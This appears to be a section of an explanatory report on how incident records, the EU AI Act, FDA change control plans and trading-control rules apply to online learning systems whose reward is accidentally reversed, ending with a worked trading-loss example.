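An incident record is most useful if it leads to an automatic check. Cloudflare turns lessons from incidents into short written rules, and AI reviewers check all new code against them. The company believes these rules would have stopped the code behind both of its 2025 outages before release. For an online learner, the equivalent is adding the episode that exposed the fault to the ordering test's file.

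### Why so few records are public

The lack of publication that Agarwal and colleagues noted matters more for rare faults than for common ones. If a company suffers an objective inversion once in ten years, its engineers may see at most one. A hundred such companies would together have about ten a year, enough to learn which alarms work if they published them. The alarm calculations also depend on the rate of real faults, which no team can estimate from its own history.

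The incidents that become public are probably unrepresentative because they are easy to notice. OpenAI's sign flip produced obviously wrong output, and Grok's posts reached millions of people. A learner's loss of a tenth of its clicks for a week would not become public.

Researchers in health trials have more reason to publish. Gonzalez and colleagues offer their problems and solutions as a template for later trials, building on a similar list from DIAMANTE, a trial that used text messages to encourage physical activity. Companies could publish similar lists without revealing their reward weights, since others could learn from just the type of change, the detection time and the check that finally worked.

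### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop these systems and put them on the market or into use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The provider of an online learner that ranks job applicants would therefore have these duties, while the provider of one that orders news stories or completes code normally would not. The Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

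Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system that rejects one group of applicants gets no data on how they would have performed, so its next version may reject them too. Providers must also address any feedback loops that remain.

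A reversed reward begins as a fault in code or settings, so the more relevant duty is probably the general one in the same article, to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this but does not require them. It also does not require drills or set a time limit for detecting faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in them.

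**Planned changes.** Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements. *Article 43*, published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Reassessing a system that keeps learning after every update would be unworkable, so the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the accompanying explanation published by the Commission, describes the exempt changes as the system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. Changes that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, are substantial modifications.

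For an online learner, this suggests documenting the limits within which the policy may change and treating the reward definition as fixed. Accidentally reversing the reward would not be a planned change, but it is unclear from Article 43 whether a provider that makes this mistake and corrects it an hour later needs a new assessment.

Even deliberate changes to settings are legally ambiguous. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer that ranks job applicants with a system it bought. If its staff adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's interface, the risks may change although nobody has touched the code or training data. Schnurr considers both this case and routine retraining on the latest year of applications ambiguous. The paper comes from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported the project. When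 it was published in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

Schnurr also shows how a planned update to one system can cause harm through another. In a hypothetical hospital, one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. An approved update to the first system changes what a "high-risk" rating means, and the second system's alarms become less reliable although nobody has modified it.

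**Monitoring.** Providers must follow a plan for monitoring the system after its release, include the plan in the technical documentation, and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027. Under the same regulation, some incident reports go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, for instance when a provider built the system on its own general-purpose model. A reversal that only made a service worse might not count as a serious incident, so it could go unreported.

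The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. The amendment does not specify whether years of continuous learning can add up to a significant design change.

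### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

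The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining method and the criteria a new version must meet. The plan can include updates that software makes automatically, so in principle it can cover an online learner.

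The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the numerical criteria to the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers. For an online learner, the criteria should use an outcome measured separately from the learner's own reward, such as a clinician's assessment.

### Controls on automated trading

Trading rules contain the most concrete requirements, and they apply whether or not the software learns. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders above set credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The Commission first enforced the rule in the Knight Capital case.

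EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test each algorithm before using it and before any substantial update. They must release it with preset limits, for example on the number of instruments and the value of orders. They also need a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. Every year they must assess their own systems. This assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

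These rules limit a firm's orders but not the objective its software optimizes. Suppose the profit signal in a trading learner has its sign reversed, and the system learns to lose a dollar at a time by buying 100 shares and immediately selling them for one cent less per share. Each order is small and correctly priced, and the firm's position keeps returning to zero. At 1,000 such trades a minute, the firm would lose $390,000 in a 6.5-hour trading day, possibly without breaching any limit on price, size or position. A limit on cumulative losses, connected to the kill function, would stop the trading much sooner.
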